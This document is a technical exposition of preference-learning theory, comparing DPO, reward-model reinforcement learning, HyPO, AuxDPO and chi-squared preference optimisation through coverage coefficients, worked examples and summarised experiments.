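$$C_{\text{lin}}=\sqrt{v^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}^{-1}\,v}$$

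The coefficient $C_{\text{lin}}$ is large if the comparator differs from the baseline in a direction along which the compared responses seldom differ. Feature coverage means that $C_{\text{lin}}$ is small for the policies that matter. Zhan and colleagues show that when rewards are linear, their general coefficient, with the denominator averaged over the actual dataset, is never larger than $C_{\text{lin}}$. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, and the number of comparisons needed grows with $d$ and $C_{\text{lin}}^2$.

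Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy. In 99% of pairs, the responses differ by one unit of length and are equally accurate. In the other 1%, they differ by one unit of accuracy and are equally long. Then $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The coefficient is $1/\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 1, for a comparator that is one unit longer than the baseline, and $1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$ for one that is one unit more accurate. Learning the value of accuracy as precisely as the value of length therefore takes about a hundred times as much data.

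Comparisons provide information about a feature only when the responses within a pair differ in it. A dataset may contain accurate and inaccurate responses in equal numbers, but if annotators only compare accurate responses with accurate ones and inaccurate responses with inaccurate ones, the dataset provides no information about the value of accuracy. Features that always vary together cause a related problem. If the more accurate response is always longer by the same amount, the coefficient is 1 for a comparator that increases accuracy and length together and infinite for one that improves accuracy alone. Collecting more of these comparisons cannot show whether annotators were rewarding accuracy or length.

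### Favouring a response that no annotator saw

When responses share features, a policy can correctly favour a response that is missing from the data. Song and colleagues prove this for DPO with an example in which annotators compare only the first two of three responses. The weights printed in their proof, 10 and 1, make the first response the best, so the example fails as printed, but it works if the weights are swapped. The probabilities below assume $\beta=1$ and correctly learned reward gaps.

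| Response | Features | True reward | Compared? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 33% | 0.01% |
| $y_2$ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | Yes | 33% | 1.1% |
| $y_3$ | (0, 1) | 10 | No | 33% | 98.9% |

Going from $y_1$ to $y_2$ swaps half a unit of the first feature for half a unit of the second, and the annotators' comparisons show that this raises the reward by 4.5. Going from $y_2$ to $y_3$ makes the same swap again, so the model predicts another increase of 4.5. DPO therefore lowers the probability of both $y_1$ and $y_2$, the responses it was trained on, and shifts that probability to $y_3$, which was absent from the training data and in this case is the best response.

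The ratio of probabilities for $y_3$ is infinite because the data never contain it. But if the baseline is an equal mix of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the average feature difference between $y_3$ and the baseline is 1.5 times the difference between $y_2$ and $y_1$, so $C_{\text{lin}}$ is only 1.5. The comparisons vary the features in just one direction, which is enough here because moving the weights in the other direction adds the same amount to both and raises all three rewards equally. Zhu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the weights to sum to zero.

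All of this assumes that the features capture everything that affects the reward, and that the reward is linear in them. If $y_3$ also contained an invented citation, and neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ did, the inferred value would still be 10, which would be wrong. The example also treats the features as fixed. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's training could change them too, but they leave this out to simplify the analysis.

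Song and colleagues tested both situations on simulated preferences. The first test had 100 responses with 16 shared features, and its 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the responses, not including the best one. DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model both raised the best response's probability, while the probability of preferred responses in the data fell. The second test had 500 responses with no shared features, and its comparisons covered half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the data contained no information about their quality.

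Several researchers have observed DPO lowering the probability of both winning and losing responses, which means that probability is moving to responses outside the data. This shift can be useful generalisation or arbitrary drift, depending on the features, and the training curves alone don't show which it is.

### The cost of near-certain preferences

The factor $\kappa$ in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee arises because annotators reveal the size of a reward gap only through how often they disagree. It does not depend on which responses the data cover. A response whose reward is higher by 8 loses about one comparison in 3,000, and one whose reward is higher by 10 loses about one in 22,000. After 1,000 comparisons, both have most likely won every time. Some inconsistency among annotators is therefore useful, since perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order of the responses.

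Formally, $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible reward gaps. If the largest gap is $r_{\max}$, then $\kappa = 2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$, and the number of comparisons in the guarantee grows with $\kappa^2$:

| Largest reward gap | How often the better response wins | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 490 |
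| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million |

The guarantees in Zhu et al. and in Rashidinejad and Tian contain similar exponential factors. These factors multiply the coverage term, so a guarantee can be useless even when the dataset's coverage coefficient is near 1.

$\kappa$ may be too pessimistic. It is calculated from the flattest part of the curve, even if hardly any compared pairs lie there. A gap of 10 is also easy to measure if the data link the two responses through four intermediate ones spaced 2 apart, because the better response in each neighbouring pair wins only 88% of the time. And Zhan and colleagues' lower bounds do not include the exponential factor, so they don't show that it is unavoidable.

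The factor is most troublesome when rewards add up over many steps, because $r_{\max}$ can then grow with $H$ and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with length. For this case, Zhan and colleagues analyse feedback in which annotators compare single actions taken from the same state. The exponential then depends on how much one action can change the outcome, which may be far less than the range of total rewards. Their analysis assumes that near-ties for the best action are rare, and that annotators judge each action by the outcome that would follow if every later action were the best possible. For text, the states are unfinished responses, which makes that judgment hard for annotators. The data would still have to cover the unfinished responses that the best policy passes through.

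## Which policies must be covered: DPO against reward-model training

DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model can use the same comparisons and, in theory, aim at the same policy, but Song and colleagues argue that they differ in how much the data must cover. In their analysis, DPO needs all-policy coverage, whereas reinforcement learning needs only KL-ball coverage if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. KL-ball coverage means that the largest ratio to the reference policy is acceptably small for every policy within a given KL divergence of it. Song and colleagues offer this difference as one explanation for why online methods often beat offline ones in practice.

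### The argument

The analysis assumes the data come from the reference policy, so $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its performance measure for a policy $\pi$ is $J_\beta(\pi)$, the KL-regularised objective with the true reward instead of the learned one.

Song and colleagues also assume more accuracy from DPO than comparisons can provide. A DPO policy has an implicit reward, $h_\pi+\beta\log Z$, and they assume that its mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon$, without allowing for an unknown constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot determine. This assumption still bounds only the average error, whereas the common claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF requires the implicit reward to be correct on every response, which they consider unrealistic.

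Suppose first that no policy's ratio to the reference policy exceeds $C_{\text{all}}$. Their Theorem 4.1 then limits DPO's shortfall, for some constant $c$:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\;\le\; c\,C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The proof compares a response from the best policy with one from the trained policy. The trained policy's shortfall is at most the average error in the estimated reward gap between the two responses. The pair ratio is at most $C_{\text{all}}^2$, so its square root is at most $C_{\text{all}}$.

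By Proposition 4.1, if all-policy coverage fails because the reference policy gives some response zero probability, then at least one policy meets the accuracy assumption but has $J_\beta=-\infty$. Song and colleagues prove the same for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss, even when the policy minimises the IPO loss exactly on unlimited data.

For reinforcement learning, they assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. In the exact solution, both $r_\phi/\beta$ and $\log Z$ then lie between $-R'/\beta$ and $R'/\beta$, so the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$ (Lemma 4.1). The data therefore only have to cover policies inside a ball of that radius. Theorem 4.2 gives the same bound as before, but replaces $C_{\text{all}}$ with $C_{\text{ball}}$, the largest ratio inside the ball.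 $C_{\text{ball}}$ is at most $C_{\text{all}}$ because the ball is a subset of all policies.

### A counterexample with three responses

A numerical example illustrates the proof of Proposition 4.1. Let $\beta=1$, and suppose the reference policy generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 1/2 each and never generates $y_3$. The true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 0.3 and about −0.43, so $Z=1$ for the best policy.

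Suppose DPO returns a policy whose implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both covered responses, a mean squared error of only 0.01. The policy generates $y_1$ with probability $0.5\,e^{0.2}$, or 61.1%, and $y_2$ with probability $0.5\,e^{-0.53}$, or 29.4%. The remaining 9.5% must go to $y_3$.

| Response | Reference policy | Best policy | A policy DPO may return | Reinforcement learning with the same two errors |
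|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 50% | 67.5% | 61.1% | 67.5% |
| $y_2$ | 50% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 32.5% |
| $y_3$ | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |

The KL divergence includes the term $0.095\log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite, so $J_\beta=-\infty$. In the last column, a separate reward model makes the same two errors and gives $y_3$ any finite score. The probability of $y_3$ stays at zero because its reference probability of zero is multiplied by a finite number, and the shared error of 0.1 cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

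The DPO policy also gets the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ exactly right, at 0.73, so no number of comparisons between them can distinguish it from the best policy. Any policy that keeps these two responses in the ratio 67.5 to 32.5 has the same DPO loss, even if it produces $y_3$ 99% of the time. Only the extra accuracy that Song and colleagues assume for DPO limits the probability of $y_3$ to 9.5%.

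### What the counterexample leaves open

The proposition shows that a bad minimiser exists, but not that training would find it. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question whether DPO could output such a policy. In the simplest setup, where each response has its own adjustable score, it wouldn't. A plain gradient step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so training from the reference policy leaves $y_3$ at zero and ends at the best policy. This result depends on the setup, though, since DPO did move probability to unseen responses in the simulation without shared features that Song and colleagues ran.

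The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term, so it would occur even if $y_3$ had the highest true reward of the three responses. It also requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model sampled without truncation never assigns. If the reference policy produced $y_3$ once in a million samples, and $y_3$ had a true reward of 0, putting the same 9.5% probability on $y_3$ would leave $J_\beta$ about 1.0 below the best policy's. At once in a trillion, the loss would be about 2.3.

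A construction in the appendix to Song and colleagues' paper shows that DPO can fail seriously even when the reference policy gives no response zero probability. Suppose $\beta=1$, every response has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy generates one particular response once in 160,000 times. If the implicit reward is 20 too high for that response and correct for all others, its mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.0025, but the resulting policy generates that response 99.97% of the time.

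If the reward model were capped at 5, the policy would write the response only 0.09% of the time. This protection weakens quickly as $\beta$ falls. The share is 12% at $\beta=0.5$ and back to 99.97% at $\beta=0.25$.

The main asymmetry in the argument is that it caps the reward model's scores but not DPO's log-ratio. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning route could fail in the same way if the scores were unbounded. They justify the cap by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, while nothing comparable limits the log-ratio in DPO. That fairly describes standard practice, but a developer could limit DPO's log-ratios too. The result therefore largely separates bounded rewards from unbounded ones, which happens to match how each method is usually run.

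### A guarantee for DPO with bounded probabilities

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse a family of offline methods that includes DPO and IPO, and they do impose such a limit. They assume that the log-probability of every response, under every policy in the class, lies between $-B/4$ and $B/4$. The data then only have to cover one policy, $\pi^*$, which minimises the loss on every possible pair. For DPO, this is the usual best policy if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class contains that policy. Their main theorem is

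$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{B}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the trained policy's excess loss, $C$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^*$, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the policy moves away from its minimum.

This result appears to show that single-policy coverage is enough for DPO, which Song and colleagues seem to rule out. Part of the explanation is that the two results measure failure differently. The KL divergence in this result averages over the best policy's responses, so a little probability on other responses barely increases it. The policy that put 9.5% of its probability on $y_3$ has $J_\beta=-\infty$, but its KL divergence from the best policy is only 0.1.

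The constant $e^B$ explains the rest. Among $K$ possible responses, any policy gives at least one a probability of $1/K$ or less, so the assumption can only hold if $e^B$ is at least $K^4$. When the reference policy obeys the same limit, no policy can give a response more than $e^{B/4}$ times the probability that the reference policy gives it. The assumptions therefore already guarantee all-policy coverage, but they make the constant in the bound enormous.

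The theorem is more useful as a guide to design. The squared loss in IPO has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the log-ratios grow, and DPO has no separate term to keep them small. Agarwal and colleagues also examine the normalising policy, whose probabilities the loss divides by. This choice affects the policy that training targets, and the reference policy gives the usual KL-regularised target. The sampling policy, which produced the compared responses, affects the result through $C$. In a small summarisation experiment, the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss, and dropping the reference probabilities made the policy slightly but consistently worse. Agarwal and colleagues note that the squared loss, despite its better curvature, matches a less realistic model of how people choose.

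### How much weaker KL-ball coverage is

Song and colleagues say that $C_{\text{ball}}$ can be "much better" than $C_{\text{all}}$. If the reference policy gives some response zero probability, the difference is infinite, because the ball excludes any policy that gives that response a positive probability. For a language model with full support, the difference can be small.

Suppose a policy writes one response with extra probability $p$ and otherwise follows the reference policy, which gives that response probability $q$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $p\log(1/q)$, and its probability ratio on that response is at least $p/q$. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, then with $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the ball has radius 40 and $p$ can be about 0.037. $C_{\text{ball}}$ is then at least $3.7\times10^{468}$, compared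 with $10^{470}$ for $C_{\text{all}}$. This lowers the theorem's requirement by a factor of at most 27, which makes no practical difference.

The reinforcement learning route has a better guarantee, which comes directly from the bounded reward. Its exact solution can raise the probability of any response above the reference probability by at most a factor of $e^{2R'/\beta}$, however many responses there are. With $R'=1$, that factor is about 7 at $\beta=1$ and about $2\times10^{17}$ at $\beta=0.05$. Song and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning needs KL-ball coverage. The exact solution doesn't need it if the true reward obeys the same bound, because this factor can then replace $C_{\text{ball}}$ in the proof. They also conjecture that covering only the best policy is probably not enough, because a KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism.

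All of this also assumes that the data came from the reference policy and that training solves the objective exactly, whereas PPO only approximates the solution.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues address DPO's lack of control over KL divergence by adding a hard constraint, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 2R'/\beta$. They prove that DPO with this constraint has the same kind of guarantee as reinforcement learning. Because nobody knows the right $R'$ for DPO, they then replace the constraint with a penalty of adjustable strength $\lambda$, which gives hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO).

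Each HyPO training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of recorded comparisons. It also samples new responses from the current policy and compares their probabilities under the current and reference policies. The update lowers the probability of sampled responses that have become much more likely than they were under the reference policy. These samples need no preference labels, so HyPO avoids the reward model and value model that PPO uses, but it still has to generate text during training.

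In the three-response example, a policy that writes $y_3$ 9.5% of the time would soon produce it and incur HyPO's penalty. But the penalty only indicates that $y_3$ is unlikely under the reference policy, and provides no evidence about whether it is a good response.

The first experiments used two sizes of the open Pythia language model and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4 judged the summaries. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

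| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The drop in KL is large compared with the variation between runs, as expected, since HyPO penalises KL directly. The gain in win rate is clear for the larger model but less certain for the smaller one, where the difference is 4.3 points and each method varies by about 2.5. Song and colleagues also trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, and HyPO again stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO.

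For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answers to instructions, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

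These results fit the theory, but they don't test it closely. None of the experiments varied coverage or measured a coefficient, and extra regularisation might help for reasons unrelated to coverage. The TL;DR comparisons didn't come from the Pythia reference policies, so the assumption $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fails in that experiment. HyPO's win rates were also lower than those reported for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online reinforcement learning, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalise better.

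### When a model cannot represent the answer

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine another possible cause, which is that the reward model or the policy can't represent the right answer. They ask what each route would achieve in that case with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result |
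|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | Reinforcement learning is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same rewards |

In the second row, reinforcement learning uses the true reward to select the best policy available, while DPO selects the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. In the third row, the reward model loses information that DPO keeps. The first row also requires the reference policy to give every response some probability, as the three-response example shows. With full support, unlimited data makes any finite concentrability coefficient harmless. A gap between DPO and PPO in an experiment is therefore not, by itself, evidence of poor coverage.

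Shi and colleagues also find that DPO and reward-model training differ when data are limited, even if both models can represent the answer. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a DPO policy generates one token at a time and so has to encode how promising each unfinished response is. That depends on the reference policy as well as the reward, so a reward that depends on only a few features can become a much more complicated target for DPO.

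In a constructed two-token task, the first token's reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. Since $d/n$ falls faster as $n$ grows, these bounds favour the reward model only while $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k\log d)$. With 4,096 features, of which 10 matter, that is about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. In experiments with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

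Gopalan and colleagues see DPO's central problem as a policy class that can't represent the true reward. They prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair of responses by how often annotators compared it. If no policy in the class matches the true reward, DPO's choice depends on those frequencies.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, so no policy's ratio to it can exceed 3. The policy has only one parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first response therefore means lowering the second. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO learns correctly that the first is better, which pushes $\theta$ up and drives down the best response. With $\beta=1$, the results are:

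| Response | True reward | Reference policy | DPO | Reinforcement learning with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Second | 2 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| Third | 0 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average true reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that all-policy coverage is not sufficient for DPO. That is correct if coverage means coverage by the reference policy, but it doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, because their example violates the theorem's other assumptions. The policy is too simple to give an accurate implicit reward, and the compared pairs are badly unbalanced instead of being independent draws from the reference policy. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, as independent draws would give, DPO would move the policy in the right direction and raise the average reward to about 1.17.

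Even language models with billions of parameters are far too small to set the probability of every possible response separately. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A constraint keeps these numbers from changing which policy reinforcement learning would choose, at least for small movements away from the reference policy. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

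## Pessimism: settling for the policies the data cover

Song and colleagues suspect that a KL penalty is too weak to make up for missing coverage. Pessimistic algorithms add a stronger safeguard by scoring each policy by the lowest value consistent with the comparisons, so a response can't be favored just because its estimate happens to be too high. The drawback is that they also avoid responses that may be excellent but rarely appear in the data.

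### The best policy under the worst reward

The algorithm in Zhan and colleagues starts by fitting a reward model to the comparisons as usual. It then collects every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood comes within some slack $\zeta$ of the best fit. Call this set $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$. Finally, it returns the policy that does best under the least favourable member of the set:

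$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[r]\big)$$

The baseline $\nu$ is there because comparisons reveal differences in reward and not its level.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, take $\zeta=3$. About 500 comparisons between A and B narrow their reward gap to between 0.75 and 1.25. The only data on C are its two lucky wins, so its reward could be anything from −0.7 to the ceiling of 5. A policy that mostly writes C therefore has a very low worst case, and the algorithm returns a policy that writes A almost every time. That policy's true average reward is close to 1, compared with 0.14 for the KL-regularised policy.

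The reason this works is short. Let $V(\pi)$ be the worst-case value in the formula above, and suppose the true reward belongs to the set, which a large enough $\zeta$ makes very likely. The trained policy's true advantage over the baseline is then at least $V(\hat\pi)$, which is at least $V(\pi^*)$ for any comparator. So

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big(J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}_\nu[r^*]\big)-V(\pi^*)$$

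The right-hand side is now only the amount by which the worst plausible reward underestimates the comparator's value. It no longer includes the loss from overestimating the value of the policy that training selects. Zhan and colleagues' preference coefficient bounds this amount, so their guarantee requires coverage of the comparator alone, and it holds for all comparators at once.

Zhu and colleagues had already worked out the case of linear rewards, where the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. If the ellipsoid has radius $\gamma$, the worst case $V(\pi)$ is the policy's fitted advantage over the baseline minus $\gamma$ times the policy's linear coefficient.

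Under this formula, pessimism can also reject the policy with the higher estimated reward. In the earlier example with two features, the linear coefficient was about 1 for a policy that writes one unit longer and 10 for one that is one unit more accurate. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.2 for length and 1 for accuracy, and $\gamma=0.1$. The longer policy then scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the more accurate one scores 1 − 1 = 0. Pessimism selects the longer policy, even though the fitted weight for accuracy is five times the weight for length.

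No such formula exists for neural networks. To score even one policy, a developer would have to search through every network that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then search again whenever the policy changed. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the strict limit on likelihood with a penalty. Huang and colleagues looked for a form of pessimism that needs no more computation than DPO.

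### Why a KL penalty is too weak

If the reward has range $R$, the exact solution with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to $e^{R/\beta}$. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength lowers this limit to $1+R/\beta$.

| $R/\beta$ | Largest ratio, KL only | Largest ratio, KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
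| 5 | 150 | 6 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 41 |

A stricter penalty isn't necessarily better, since an infinite penalty would leave the reference policy unchanged. The reason to use chi-squared is that it tracks the possible error in a policy's estimated value. When the data come from the reference policy, that error grows with $\sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}}$, and the chi-squared divergence is $C_{\text{avg}}$ up to a constant.

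A KL divergence penalty grows far too slowly to keep up with the possible error in a policy's estimated value. Suppose a policy writes one response half the time and otherwise follows the reference policy. If the reference probability of that response is one in a million, the KL divergence is 6.2, and the value error can be about 500 times the root mean squared error on the data. At one in a trillion, the KL divergence roughly doubles to 13.1, but the multiplier grows a thousandfold to 500,000.

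### Changing one function in DPO

A developer could keep the usual reward model and simply add the chi-squared term to the reinforcement learning objective. Huang and colleagues analyse that version too, but their main proposal is a modified DPO, which they call chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO). It starts from the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

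Write $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability ratio. At the optimum, the slope of the penalty matches the reward for every response, apart from a constant for each prompt. The chi-squared term contributes $\rho-1$ to the slope and the KL term contributes $\log\rho+1$, so

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\big(\rho(x,y)\big)+\text{constant}(x),\qquad \phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

As in DPO, the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, which gives the loss

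$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(\rho_w)-\beta\phi(\rho_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the ratios for the winning and losing responses, and the clipping limits the difference to the range $[-2R, 2R]$. Apart from the clipping, $\chi$PO differs from DPO only in its link function, which turns a probability ratio into an implicit reward. $\chi$PO uses $\rho+\log\rho$ where DPO uses $\log\rho$.

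The extra $\rho$ means that a small change in the policy can represent a large reward. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the comparisons suggest that one response's reward is 1 higher than that of another response whose ratio is 1. To represent that gap, DPO has to make the better response 22,000 times as likely as before, while $\chi$PO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely.

The KL term is kept because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the equation linking reward and ratio no longer holds. The logarithm in the KL term prevents this because it falls without limit as the ratio approaches zero. The guarantee is the same for any positive fraction of the KL weight used above.

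### The guarantee and its proof

Huang and colleagues assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class contains the optimum of the objective above. They also assume that no policy's implicit reward gaps exceed some limit $V$. With high probability, the following then holds for every comparator $\pi^*$, up to constant factors:

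$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},\qquad \varepsilon^2=\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $C$ is the comparator's average ratio to the reference policy, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Choosing $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three terms equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$.

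The proof treats the trained policy as a reward model. Its implicit reward is the best fit to the comparisons, so its gaps are accurate on the data, with mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. The trained policy also maximises the regularised objective under its own implicit reward. The shortfall against a comparator therefore splits into two parts, as before:

- The comparator may look worse than it is. The estimation error contributes up to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ and the penalty contributes about $\beta C$.
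- The trained policy may look better than it is, by up to $\sqrt{\hat C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\hat C$ is its own coefficient. But it has also paid a penalty of about $\beta\hat C$, and $\sqrt{\hat C\varepsilon^2}-\beta\hat C$ is never more than $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, whatever $\hat C$ is.

The second step removes the need for all-policy coverage. The proof holds for DPO until the end, because DPO's policy also maximises the KL-regularised objective under its own implicit reward. It fails there because a KL penalty can't offset an error that grows with $\sqrt{\hat C}$.

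The limit $V$ is somewhat suspect because it implies that no policy in the class has a ratio much above $V/\beta$, which is a form of all-policy coverage. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem for DPO used a similar assumption. Huang and colleagues reply that the assumption adds little restriction here, because their target policy already has ratios of at most about $R/\beta$, whereas a class that contains DPO's target may need to allow ratios of $e^{R/\beta}$. They add that treating the limit as ordinary all-policy coverage would give a weaker bound than the one they prove.

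The exponential factor $e^{4R}$ comes from near-certain preferences, not from pessimism, and extra annotation can remove it. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add to each comparison an estimate of how much better the preferred response is. They prove that versions of DPO trained on accurate estimates avoid the exponential dependence on $R$, and that moderate errors in the estimates do little harm.

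### Four responses and a wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two methods with four responses to one prompt, called Safe, Best, Bad and Dull here. The learner is given the values of Safe (0.5) and Dull (0). It is also given that one of the other two responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. The reference policy generates each of these two with probability $1/2n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

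With $n=10$, there is a 12% chance that neither of them appears in the data. The two candidate rewards then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. With $\beta=0.1$, the results are:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Best | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
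| Dull | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods start from the same wrong reward. DPO follows it almost completely and performs far worse than the reference policy. $\chi$PO makes the bad response five times as likely as it was, but moves most of the remaining probability to Safe. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data. Several researchers have observed this pattern in practice, and in this example it is clearly harmful.

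Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ exaggerates the gap, because $\chi$PO has an extra penalty. With the best $\beta$ for each method on this example, the average true reward is about 0.34 for DPO ($\beta\approx0.56$) and 0.37 for $\chi$PO ($\beta\approx0.15$). Full pessimism, the max-min rule, reaches 0.5, because always writing Safe earns 0.5 under either candidate reward and no policy has a better worst case.

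Tuning $\beta$ helps DPO less as the dataset grows. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which Safe is only slightly better than the alternatives. A large $\beta$ leaves too much probability on those alternatives, while a small one still overoptimises on the first prompt. With probability at least 6%, DPO's shortfall against always writing Safe is then of order $1/\log n$ or worse for every $\beta$. For $\chi$PO, the shortfall is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as much data with $\chi$PO, but roughly the square of the original amount with DPO.

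### Summarising Reddit posts

Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on the TL;DR summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. The table gives win rates over three runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
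| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

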